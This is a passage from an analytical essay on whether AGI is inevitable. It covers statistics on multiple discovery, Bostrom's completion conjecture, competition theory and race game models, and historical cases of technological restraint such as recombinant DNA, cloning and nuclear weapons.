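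More recent data fit the Poisson model badly. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) selected 12,564 highly cited and disruptive papers published between 1900 and 2020. They counted papers as multiple discoveries if they displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later researchers cited the new papers and stopped citing that work. A few earlier works were displaced by far more papers than a Poisson distribution predicts. They found the same long tail in Merton's 264 cases, in Simonton's larger collection of 1,434, and in a database of protein structures.

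Li and colleagues take this as support for Merton's main claim, that discoveries come from their historical context and are inevitable, even though his mathematics was wrong. It is plausible that discoveries come from their context, but it doesn't follow that they are inevitable. We would expect a long tail if some findings attract crowds and others attract almost nobody, and such uneven attention can increase both the share of findings that several people make and the share that nobody makes. Suppose half of all possible findings have an average of 1.8 potential discoverers and the other half have 0.2. The overall average is still 1, but the share that several people make rises from 26% to 28%, and the share that nobody makes rises from 37% to 49%.

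Their measure can also overcount simultaneous discoveries, because two papers can displace the same reference without making the same discovery. One of their cases is the double helix of DNA, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. The search is also difficult to automate. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), a study of a related method, classed 64 of 80 closely matched papers as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those the same authors had spread their findings over several publications.

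### How much backup a discovery has

A better test starts from all discoveries in some field and counts how many had a second discoverer. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one team working on them. The rate was lower still among American patents. Between 1998 and 2014, patent officials issued 1,329 decisions in disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

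Those figures are far from Merton's picture. Clancy calculates that if the original discoverer had given up, and there were a 2–3% chance each year of somebody else publishing the idea, the chance that nobody would publish it within twenty years would be between 54% and 67%.

But this treats every idea alike, and people work harder on the ones that look important. The most popular group of related proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. If an idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, the chance that nobody has found it after twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the central discoveries would fairly reliably be made whoever was doing the research, but the more peripheral ones would not. He thinks the discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

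Political divisions provide something like a natural experiment, because they separate researchers who have the same physics, the same logic and nearly the same starting knowledge. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the subjects the two sides wrote about grew less similar each year until the war ended. The Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians for much longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. These differences are hard to reconcile with a fixed order for particular results, though separated communities might still have arrived at the same major ones.

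AGI would be a major invention, and people recognise this. Several companies and many thousands of researchers want to build it, so if one group found a workable route and abandoned it, another would very probably find it too. The steps along the way may have depended more on particular people. Neural networks, on which today's leading models depend, spent long periods out of favour, and a fairly small number of researchers kept working on them. If those people had given up, others might have taken years to return to the idea, though nobody can say how many.

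### The completion conjecture

The figures for missed discoveries describe one round of attempts. If people keep trying, they eventually find most of what was missed. If each generation has an average of one potential discoverer for every finding still open, the first generation misses 37% of possible findings, but only e^(−5), or 0.7%, remain after five generations. Chance can therefore make the date of a discovery very uncertain even when there is little doubt that someone will eventually make it.

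Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture expresses this idea without the statistics. It holds that unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them. It does not specify when or in what order they will obtain them. The conjecture covers capabilities rather than particular devices, so long-distance flight would satisfy it whether people used aeroplanes or some other machine.

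Bostrom's conjecture applies only if research continues. A war or a plague that ended research for good would break that condition. A permanent ban on AGI alone would not, so long as other research went on, so the conjecture implies that the ban would eventually fail. This is plausible, because other research would keep making computers cheaper and the brain better understood, and AGI would get easier to build with every decade. But the same arithmetic shows how the conjecture could fail. Suppose the expected number of discoverers were 1 in the first generation, and enforcement halved it in each generation after that. The expected total over all future time would be 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and the chance that nobody ever makes the discovery would be e^(−2), about 14%.

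Bostrom pairs the conjecture with differential technological development, the policy of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, rather than treating it as a reason for fatalism. Even if every important technology arrives eventually, people can still influence the order, which could determine whether a defence exists before the threat does.

### Whether people can choose the order

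Drago bases his reply to Mechanize on this policy. He accepts that the internet could not have come before industry, but he thinks that people at a given stage of development can choose among many next steps. In computer security, for example, he argues that nothing in the technology requires attack tools to come before defence tools. He also points to renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years while it was too expensive to compete, and to the Apollo programme, which produced many technologies earlier than ordinary commercial development would have.

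Renewable energy is the better example for Drago's argument. People foresaw the harm of fossil fuels and used subsidies to bring renewables forward. The case was also favourable, because a kilowatt-hour from a solar panel does the same job as one from coal. Drago hopes that AI that helps people do their work, without replacing them, can be a similar substitute for full automation. Barnett and colleagues had already raised an objection to this. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Where customers want the result and don't care who produces it, the substitute will struggle to compete. By late 2026 developers were already selling agents that work alone for long stretches, so the AI Drago prefers would now have to catch up rather than be developed first.

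Drago's argument is stronger when he turns to the history of AI. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion-dollar pledge from donors who expected no return, and Google published the design behind modern language models when it could have kept it secret. Drago infers that such choices brought general intelligence decades closer. "Decades" is a guess, and another company might have made similar choices soon afterwards, but the choices clearly affected who led the field and how openly it worked.

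Drago also calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues limit their claim to technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages, and anyone can say of an abandoned technology that its advantages must have been too small. The charge is fair when people judge the advantages only afterwards. It has less force for AGI, because both sides have said in advance that the advantages would be enormous. If governments held AGI back for fifty years, that would show the claim to be false.

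Economists have a more exact account of how early choices last, which they call path dependence. Brian Arthur modelled it with two competing technologies. Suppose buyers arrive in random order, half of them preferring design A by 10 points and half preferring design B by 10 points, and each existing user of a design makes it 1 point more attractive to the next buyer. Once A leads by more than 10 users, even buyers who would otherwise prefer B choose A, and B never recovers. Which design wins depends on who came first, and it need not be the one that would have served everybody better. Paul David's example is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists learned because offices had it and offices bought because typists knew it. Critics dispute whether the rival layouts were much better, so QWERTY is good evidence that a standard can persist but weaker evidence that an inferior one can.

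The conditions for this kind of lock-in exist in AI. Chip designers, programmers and researchers have all adapted their work to one family of neural networks, which makes every alternative harder to try. Path dependence therefore counts against the idea that physics determines a single form of AGI. It also means that whatever form AGI development takes will become harder to change as more people adopt it.

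Even if a technology is certain to arrive, how it arrives can vary. Keller, who accepts a good deal of technological determinism, draws a comparison with the end of the British Empire in *Water Above the Ocean*. Britain was always going to lose control of its large colonies, he argues, but Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Political history is a loose guide to technology, but the same reasoning applies. Two worlds that both develop AGI could differ in who controls it, how well people understand it and how many are hurt during its development.

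Some critics of determinism put more weight on individuals. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false, and did not report it as an attack. A different officer might have helped start a nuclear war. The case shows that one person can greatly affect whether civilisation continues, which is the condition in Bostrom's conjecture. It shows much less about the order of invention, because if one inventor is missing, someone else can usually do the work. In 1936, for example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved, using quite different formalisms, that no general method can decide every mathematical question of a certain kind. Without Turing, computer science would probably still have had the theorem, but would for a while have lacked his much more intuitive picture of a machine.

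Another objection is that the historical record comes from a world that barely tried to steer its technology. Inventors acted separately, and almost nobody had the means to decide for humanity which technologies to leave alone. A civilisation with better treaties, monitoring and forecasting might choose its path deliberately, and past rates of multiple discovery would then be a poor guide. Coordination would break the Poisson model's assumption that discoverers act independently, since one agreement could remove most of them together. This is a sound reason not to treat past patterns as laws, but it gives little reason to expect coordination, because the ability to coordinate would have to grow faster than AI does, and no trend establishes that it will.

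### Whether a frontier model resembles the telephone

Most famous inventions that several people made independently required little money or equipment. Two young chemists each found the aluminium process with modest equipment, and a government that wanted to prevent it would have had to watch every laboratory with a battery. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, needs vast numbers of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and a large team, which only a few organisations can assemble.

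An invention is easier to stop when a few large projects are pursuing it than when many inventors are, even if the odds of success are similar. If 1,000 inventors each have a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7%. If five huge projects each have a 60% chance, the chance that all of them fail is 1%. Stopping four-fifths of the effort raises the chance of failure to 37% in the first case and 40% in the second. This would take persuading 800 people in the first case but only four organisations in the second, and organisations with enormous buildings are easier to find.

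Very expensive projects can also remain singletons for a long time. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and more than half a century later no other country had done so, although several had the necessary science. The comparison makes the case for restraint look stronger than it is, because a Moon landing earns little money and AGI might earn a great deal. But it does show that large projects need continued funding. Once technically possible, they don't arise "almost spontaneously", as Barnett and colleagues claim.

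Skilled people are another bottleneck. Drago argues that few researchers meaningfully advance the frontier, and cites Meta's reported billion-dollar offer to one of them. If that is right, a few of these researchers could slow a project by refusing to work on it, so they would be much less replaceable than Merton's theory implies. This argument weakens as AI does more of the research itself.

Lone inventors are shut out of building AGI only while it takes a large, expensive project. Chips improve, and researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less computing power. Many people can also copy or rediscover the ideas behind a model, which spread more easily than the data centres that train it. A project that only five organisations could afford today may be affordable for fifty in some later decade, and eventually for groups that nobody is watching. AGI would then be more like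 the telephone, which more than one inventor developed independently.

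## How competition makes a useful technology hard to refuse

As long as only a few organisations can afford to build a frontier model, they could in principle all decide to stop. Vinge and other defenders of inevitability expect competition to prevent that. Since Vinge's 1993 paper, political scientists have described the mechanism more carefully and tested part of it on two centuries of data. Researchers who worry about AI have also modelled a race to AGI.

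### Dafoe's theory

Some groups adopt a technology that others refuse. If it makes its users richer or better armed, they can outsell the others, buy up what they own or conquer them. The groups that refused then have to copy the technology or lose wealth and power. As this repeats, most surviving societies come to use whatever helps them compete, even if most people would have preferred to live differently. The political scientist Allan Dafoe called this process "military–economic adaptationism" in *On Technological Determinism* (2015).

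Dafoe argues that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through" the door that, according to critics of determinism, technology merely opens. He made the argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, when he was working at Google DeepMind. He describes selection at several levels. A lone inventor can build more or less what they like, but a group that wants its way of life to spread needs resources and eventually has to survive competition with its neighbours.

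Dafoe's main example is Japan. For more than 200 years the Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms, and by his account they paid gunsmiths not to make any. Historians dispute how completely the Japanese gave up guns. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could sail against the wind, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to come back in a year with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan's new rulers set out to learn Western industry as fast as they could.

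The example supports the theory, but it also shows that refusal can last a long time. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea protected Japan and a country on the Asian steppes would have felt the pressure much sooner. A country that refused AGI would have less protection, because distance does little to stop a cyberattack or a cheaper competitor.

Competition can also work without an invasion. Dafoe borrows an example from the historian Thomas Hughes, who argued that small local power stations suited Britain's idea of democracy better than a national grid did. Britain kept them until they became too expensive, and the strain of war helped to force the change. (Dafoe dates this to the Second World War, but Parliament approved a national grid in 1926.) Governments often anticipate such pressure and change before it harms them. This makes the theory harder to test, because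 when a government modernises out of fear of a rival, a historian can't easily tell whether the rival was a real threat or the government merely believed in competition.

### Why scale matters

Dafoe noticed that scholars who study technology through interviews and records of particular decisions usually conclude that people's ideas and choices determine what happens, while those who study whole centuries are more likely to become determinists. He thinks both can be right at their own scale. In his analogy, wind and thrown stones explain the ripples on water, but the Moon explains the tides, and someone who noticed the link with the Moon would have been right before anyone could explain it.

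Wars are rare from day to day but common over centuries. Suppose a country that neglects a useful weapon has a 1% chance each year of meeting an enemy who exploits this. It has a 90% chance of avoiding such an enemy for ten years, but only a 13% chance of avoiding one for 200. Dafoe's theory therefore gives little reason to think that a particular company has to train a particular model in 2027, but a much better reason to doubt that one country could do without AGI for a century while its rivals used it.

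Dafoe's theory also does not fully explain why AGI would be inevitable. It explains why groups copy a technology that others already use, and nobody can copy AGI until somebody builds it. But the theory still applies to earlier AI models, because each generation is useful in itself and rivals feel pressure to match it long before anyone reaches AGI.

The theory also assumes that the technology strengthens the people who adopt it. If AGI escaped its developers' control, they would lose along with everyone else. Competition usually corrects such mistakes because other groups see the adopters fail and learn from it, but this works only if some groups survive the failure.

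### Two centuries of technology adoption

Milner and Solstad tested whether rivalry between states speeds up the spread of technology. They followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. This gave them more than 90,000 observations, each measuring how much a technology's use per person grew in one country in one year. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that replacing telegrams with telephones wouldn't count as resistance to new technology.

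To measure rivalry, they used an index of how concentrated power is among states. Each state's share of world power, *s*, is its average share of six things: total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. With *n* states, the index is

concentration = √[(Σ*s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

It equals 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has everything. In practice it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

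Milner and Solstad expected governments to welcome new technology when power was spread among countries. If a neighbour is only slightly stronger, new railways and steelworks could tip the balance in a dispute. They probably won't if one country is far stronger than the rest, so the government has little to lose by protecting domestic industries that want the new technology kept out.

The data fit this expectation. When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the predicted growth in use rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. At those rates, use would double in about 12½ years instead of about 16½. This effect was larger than that of a comparable change in how democratic a country was, or of war or civil war.

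They also found that the result held for great powers and minor powers separately, inside and outside Europe, for the twentieth century alone, and with several other measures of concentration. It held, too, when they controlled for national income, military spending and the pace of invention. When they dropped televisions and cash machines, which are not much use against a foreign threat, the effect grew by about 20%, as one would expect if security were the motive. Changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. That makes it less likely that adoption influenced concentration, though some third factor could still have caused both.

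The number of observations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Every country has the same concentration score in a given year, so there are fewer than 200 different scores. The balance of power also usually shifts slowly, so one year's score is much like the next. Milner and Solstad found the same relationship using 188 yearly world averages, but those come from only a handful of distinct periods in world politics.

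Concentration by itself accounts for about 40% of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. At the level of one technology in one country in one year, the model accounts for only about 9% of the variation, even though it also includes war, type of government and the use of the technology elsewhere. This difference is roughly what we would expect from Dafoe's point about scale, but averaging removes a lot of random variation whichever theory is right.

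Sweden's railways are their example of how competition eventually overcame resistance inside a government. The Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private attempts had failed. One of the opponents' worries was that trains would spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Nobody had attacked Sweden, and the military uses of railways were already well known, but defence suddenly seemed urgent. Parliament soon agreed to pay, and by the early 1870s almost 15% of government revenue was going into building railways.

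Milner and Solstad measured the adoption of twenty technologies and found no link between concentration and the pace at which those technologies were invented. Their results are therefore better evidence that AGI would spread once somebody had it than that rivalry will produce it. Competitive pressure also varied a great deal over the two centuries they studied, whereas people who argue that AGI is inevitable tend to treat competition as constant.

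Concentrated power can also make it easier to withhold a technology. Milner and Solstad note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear technology. They think such collusion matters most for cutting-edge technology, such as the machines that make computer chips, and that their theory may fit such technology less well. Frontier AI depends on chips made with those machines.

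### A game with two developers

A small game shows when competition makes restraint irrational and when it doesn't. Two developers each choose whether to go slowly or to race. If both go slowly, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend more and neither gains a lead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. (All the numbers in this game are illustrative.)

In this game, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival goes slowly, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people usually mean this when they call AI development an arms race.

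Now suppose that racing can cause an accident that costs both developers *L* points, whichever of them is to blame. The probability of an accident is 0 if both go slowly, 0.15 if one races and 0.2 if both do. The average payoffs become:

| Size of the shared loss | Both go slowly | Racing alone | Going slowly while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| *L* = 10 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
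| *L* = 30 | 3 | −0.5 | −3.5 | −4 |

At *L* = 10, each developer does best by matching the other. If the rival goes slowly, a developer gets 3 by going slowly and 2.5 by racing. If the rival races, the developer gets 0 by racing and −0.5 by going slowly. Matching is best whenever *L* is between 6.7 and 20. Racing is better whatever the rival does when *L* is below 6.7, and going slowly is better whatever the rival does when *L* is above 20, as it is at *L* = 30.

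In the middle range, a developer's best choice depends on what it expects from its rival. Let *q* be the probability that the rival races. At *L* = 10, going slowly earns 3 − 3.5*q* on average and racing earns 2.5 − 2.5*q*, so going slowly is better only if *q* is below one half. Two developers with the same goals and the same view of the danger could therefore both race or both go slowly, depending only on what each expects the other to do.

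The requirements for an agreement to slow down would also depend on *L*. At *L* = 0, each side gains by cheating even if the other keeps its word, so somebody has to punish cheating. At *L* = 10, neither side gains by cheating if the other keeps its word, so each mainly needs to know that the other is going slowly. That is still hard to arrange, but it doesn't require an authority stronger than both sides.

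### How a race affects safety

The only choice in that game is whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams also choose how careful to be. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster.

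A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss balance:

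*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

(If this is more than 1, teams choose full safety.) Teams are therefore less careful when they have more rivals or dislike them more. They are more careful when *μ* is large, because skill then decides the race and skimping on safety gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

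| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by cutting safety, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Real AI developers know a fair amount about each other because they publish test scores for the models they release. Secrecy might reduce the danger, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need. They prefer to reduce enmity through joint projects and shared aims, and to reduce the number of teams by encouraging mergers.

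The model assumes that AGI is inevitable, so its results don't bear directly on whether it is. A team can choose perfect safety, but the teams can't decline to build, either individually or together. The model is more useful for showing that the same race can be nearly safe or extremely dangerous depending on how many teams there are and how they feel about each other, both of which can change even if AGI is certain to arrive.

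### Whether AI has to be an arms race

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people call AI an arms race too quickly. In her version of an arms race, a player loses 1 point by building, and a player who builds alone takes 10 points from the other, so building is always the better choice. If instead any building destroys everyone, and each player loses 10 points as a result, neither gains by building, even if the other builds, because there is no prize to win. If building has a 50% chance of destroying everyone, each player does best by copying the other, as in the middle row of the two-developer game.

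Her point is good, but with her numbers the danger has to be very high before anyone holds back. If *d* is the probability of destruction, a lone builder gets 9 − 20*d* on average, which is positive until *d* reaches 45%. Grace says that she made up the numbers and that extinction would really be much worse, relative to the cost of building, than in her game. If extinction meant losing 100 points, with the prize still at 10, the threshold would fall to about 8%. In a survey she cites, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. Whether such a researcher should see AI as an arms race therefore depends heavily on how much worse extinction would be than losing to a rival.

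Assuming a greater loss from extinction changes much less for a player who expects the other to build anyway. Grace's game assumes that a second builder adds nothing to the danger, so building is still that player's better choice until *d* reaches 90%, however bad extinction is. In the two-developer game, a second racer raises the probability of an accident from 0.15 to 0.2, so a large enough loss from an accident persuades a developer to go slowly even when its rival won't. Much of the disagreement about racing depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. Joining a race seems likely to do so by leaving both sides less time for safety work, which weakens the excuse that "they will build it anyway".

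Grace also built a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and some of its safety work helps the other side. In one of her examples, unsafe AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into racing, and the rival would probably make somewhat worse use of AGI. The best response in her model is to put everything into safety, because half of that work carries over to the rival, and losing to a fairly safe rival is better than winning with unsafe AGI. Many people would conclude from the same assumptions that they should race. Grace doesn't put much weight on the details, and the result depends on the rival using the safety research. She wants to show that whether to race is sensitive to assumptions that people rarely state.

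She makes a similar point about countries. Suppose the United States would restrict AI if China weren't racing ahead. Then China could do a lot to reduce the danger by proposing that both slow down, and it could expect the United States to agree. People who treat the rival's behaviour as fixed tend to overlook this.

However, some developers don't believe the danger is serious, and they will race whatever the true payoffs are. In the two-developer game, a developer that thinks *L* is 5 races regardless of its rival. A rival that thinks *L* is 10, and knows the first developer will race, does best by racing too, though it would much prefer that both go slowly. A rival that thinks *L* is 30 still goes slowly, but this only cuts the probability of an accident from 20% to 15%. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is this optimistic, so the least worried capable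 developer has a lot of influence over how fast everyone goes.

Grace agrees that AI becomes an ordinary arms race if the risk is low enough, and that holding back may make no sense if a mistaken opponent is racing anyway. She suggests talking to the opponent. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand, she says, because they know it is bad for them, without needing a treaty, and good evidence about AI could have a similar effect. The comparison is optimistic. People can find out about sand by trying it, but the evidence about AGI is uncertain, and the people who would have to accept it often stand to make a fortune if it is wrong. Talking also has to change what each side expects the other to do, and a developer that warns about the danger while building as fast as it can gives its rivals little reason to expect restraint.

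## What past attempts to delay or give up technologies show

History has quite a lot of apparent examples of restraint, meaning a deliberate decision to delay, limit or give up a technology. They suggest that competition doesn't always defeat restraint, but people disagree about how many are genuine and whether any of them resembles AGI.

### Counting the cases

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, collected about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint. In some, one country or company decided alone, while in others several agreed or an outsider imposed the restraint. He scored each case for how strong the restraint was and how well it might transfer to AGI, but he called these scores subjective and said that many cases needed much more study. A survey of restraint also leaves out most of the attempts that failed, so it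 can't be used to estimate how often restraint works.

Maas summarised the project in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Some of the technologies he covers came later than they could have. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. People began developing other technologies and then stopped, as most governments that explored nuclear weapons did. People can also develop a technology and then not deploy it. Thierry (2026), in a thread about supposedly unstoppable technologies, cites lasers designed to blind soldiers. China was marketing one in the 1990s, but in 1995 it and the other major powers agreed to ban them.

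The delays to technologies such as the flying shuttle are weak evidence about restraint, because nobody decided to go without them. Not deploying a technology may also be less useful for AGI than it was for blinding lasers. A laser does not blind anyone while it is in storage, but a developer that trains a dangerous model has already taken some of the risk, even if the model stays in the laboratory.

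Maas thinks the historical record makes restraint look rarer than it was. People remember terrible weapons and broken treaties better than machines that nobody built. Governments may also have dropped other projects without leaving any public record. When a project stops, people can easily assume afterwards that it would never have worked. *Technologies in Decline* describes a related "innovation bias" among scholars, who have studied how technologies rise more than how they fall.

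There is probably also a bias toward overcounting restraint, because an official who cancels a hopeless project would rather call the decision prudent. Several of Maas's cases could simply have been bad investments. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were expensive as well as risky.

Electric cars are the most doubtful case. Maas says they had as much of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then declined because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, finds this implausible and blames the batteries, whose energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Batteries might have improved sooner, though, if more people had wanted electric cars. But even if Maas is right about drivers' tastes, electric cars aren't an example of restraint, because no one held them back out of concern that they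 were dangerous or wrong.

A past case is more convincing when somebody had the means and the wish to go ahead but held back or was prevented. Grace listed cases close to this: technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value, but whose development or use was much slower than it could have been because of worries about safety or ethics. Her list includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, gene drives, geoengineering, recreational drugs, human cloning and a lot of medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

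Most of these are cases of slowing or limiting a technology, which is what Grace set out to find, and she said explicitly that their value was a guess. They are evidence against the idea that slowing a valuable technology would be unheard of, but weaker evidence that the world can give one up.

### Six cases of restraint

In 1972 biologists published the first successful experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Some of their colleagues worried that altered organisms might escape. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. The committee couldn't compel anyone, but *Moratoria* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) found that all researchers complied, including those who thought the danger was exaggerated. In February 1975 a meeting at Asilomar in California replaced most of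 the moratorium with safety rules that varied with the estimated risk.

The halt lasted about seven months, with no known violations. The scientists gave up fairly little by pausing, because they expected to resume and had an interest in acting before somebody else imposed clumsier rules. The US National Institutes of Health began relaxing its guidelines within months of issuing them, as evidence mounted that the risks were smaller than feared. Asilomar is good evidence that experts can pause together, but not that they would have given up the technology if the risks had turned out to be real.

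Influenza researchers had less success. In January 2012, after two teams had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between mammals, 39 leading researchers paused such work, at first for 60 days and then indefinitely. In early 2013 they announced that they would resume in countries with approved guidelines. Herzog and Parson think the researchers treated unfounded public fear as the main problem. Safety lapses at federal laboratories made the controversy worse, and in October 2014 the US government suspended its funding for similar experiments.

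**Human reproductive cloning.** In 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Ten days later, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private researchers to hold off too. The biotechnology industry's main association immediately agreed, and several scientific societies adopted five-year moratoria. When a scientist said in 1998 that he would clone a human before Congress could forbid it, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that nobody could legally do so without its approval. Congress never passed a ban, largely because researchers feared that it would also stop useful work on cells. Attempts at an international convention failed too, but dozens of other countries passed their own bans.

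Thirty years after the birth of Dolly the sheep, there is still no credible report of a cloned human, as Thierry notes. Some of the underlying research continued, and Herzog and Parson note that new techniques fell outside narrowly written laws. But the prohibition on producing a cloned human has held without a binding global treaty.

**Heritable genome editing.** In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for changing genes. A third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019. Many countries already prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, and leading researchers called for a global moratorium, but governments never agreed on a binding one. Garrison Lovely's Guardian essay *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) describes He as the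 only scientist to have genetically engineered humans.

Grace finds human genetic modification striking because governments barely pursue it, even though it could make a country more competitive. This restraint is recent, and by 2025 some American start-ups were openly raising money for research on editing embryos. He Jiankui's case also shows that one small team could break the norm before anyone stopped it.

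President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. The ban has no expiry date, and most countries appear to have kept to it. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that decades of negotiation haven't produced a formal system for checking compliance.

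The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and lasted until the early 1990s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. This is the worst breach in any of the six cases. Yet *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a comparison of coordination problems, describes chemical and biological weapons as unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional ones. A state may therefore cheat even on a ban that takes away little military advantage, if it expects others to cheat or thinks nobody will notice.

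**Nuclear weapons.** The historian Philip Zelikow, quoted by Lovely, isn't sure when, or even if, anyone would have built an atomic bomb if the United States hadn't done so during the Second World War. Doubting whether anyone would have built one at all seems too strong, given how many physicists knew that a bomb might be possible, but a delay of some years is plausible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the period just after the war as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control, failed. One lesson researchers have drawn for AI is that rivals won't regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

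Later efforts to limit the number of nuclear states went better. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Four countries had them when he spoke, and nine have them today. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. Efforts to limit the spread included the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspections, export controls, and American promises to defend allies. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. The states that already had weapons kept them, although the number of warheads has fallen to less than 20% of its 1986 peak, according to Lovely.

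Kennedy wanted a treaty to limit nuclear testing and had reason to stress the danger, so the gap between the 25 nuclear-armed states he warned of and today's nine partly reflects a pessimistic forecast. The abandoned programmes are stronger evidence of restraint, because some of those governments could certainly have built a bomb.

Decisions about nuclear power were mostly national or local, and France built many reactors while other countries held back. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates resistance in the United States from the cancellation of a Californian plant in 1964, in Italy from a referendum in 1987, and in Germany from the government's decision in 2011 to close its plants. It estimates that the countries holding back gave up $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year.

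Restraint on nuclear power partly sustained itself by making new plants more expensive. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa explains that each doubling of total nuclear capacity used to cut the cost of building more by a constant fraction. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high costs then discouraged further building. He attributes a tenfold increase in American construction costs to safety oversight. When poor economics lead people to give up a technology, earlier restraint can be part of the cause.

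### Three attempts that failed

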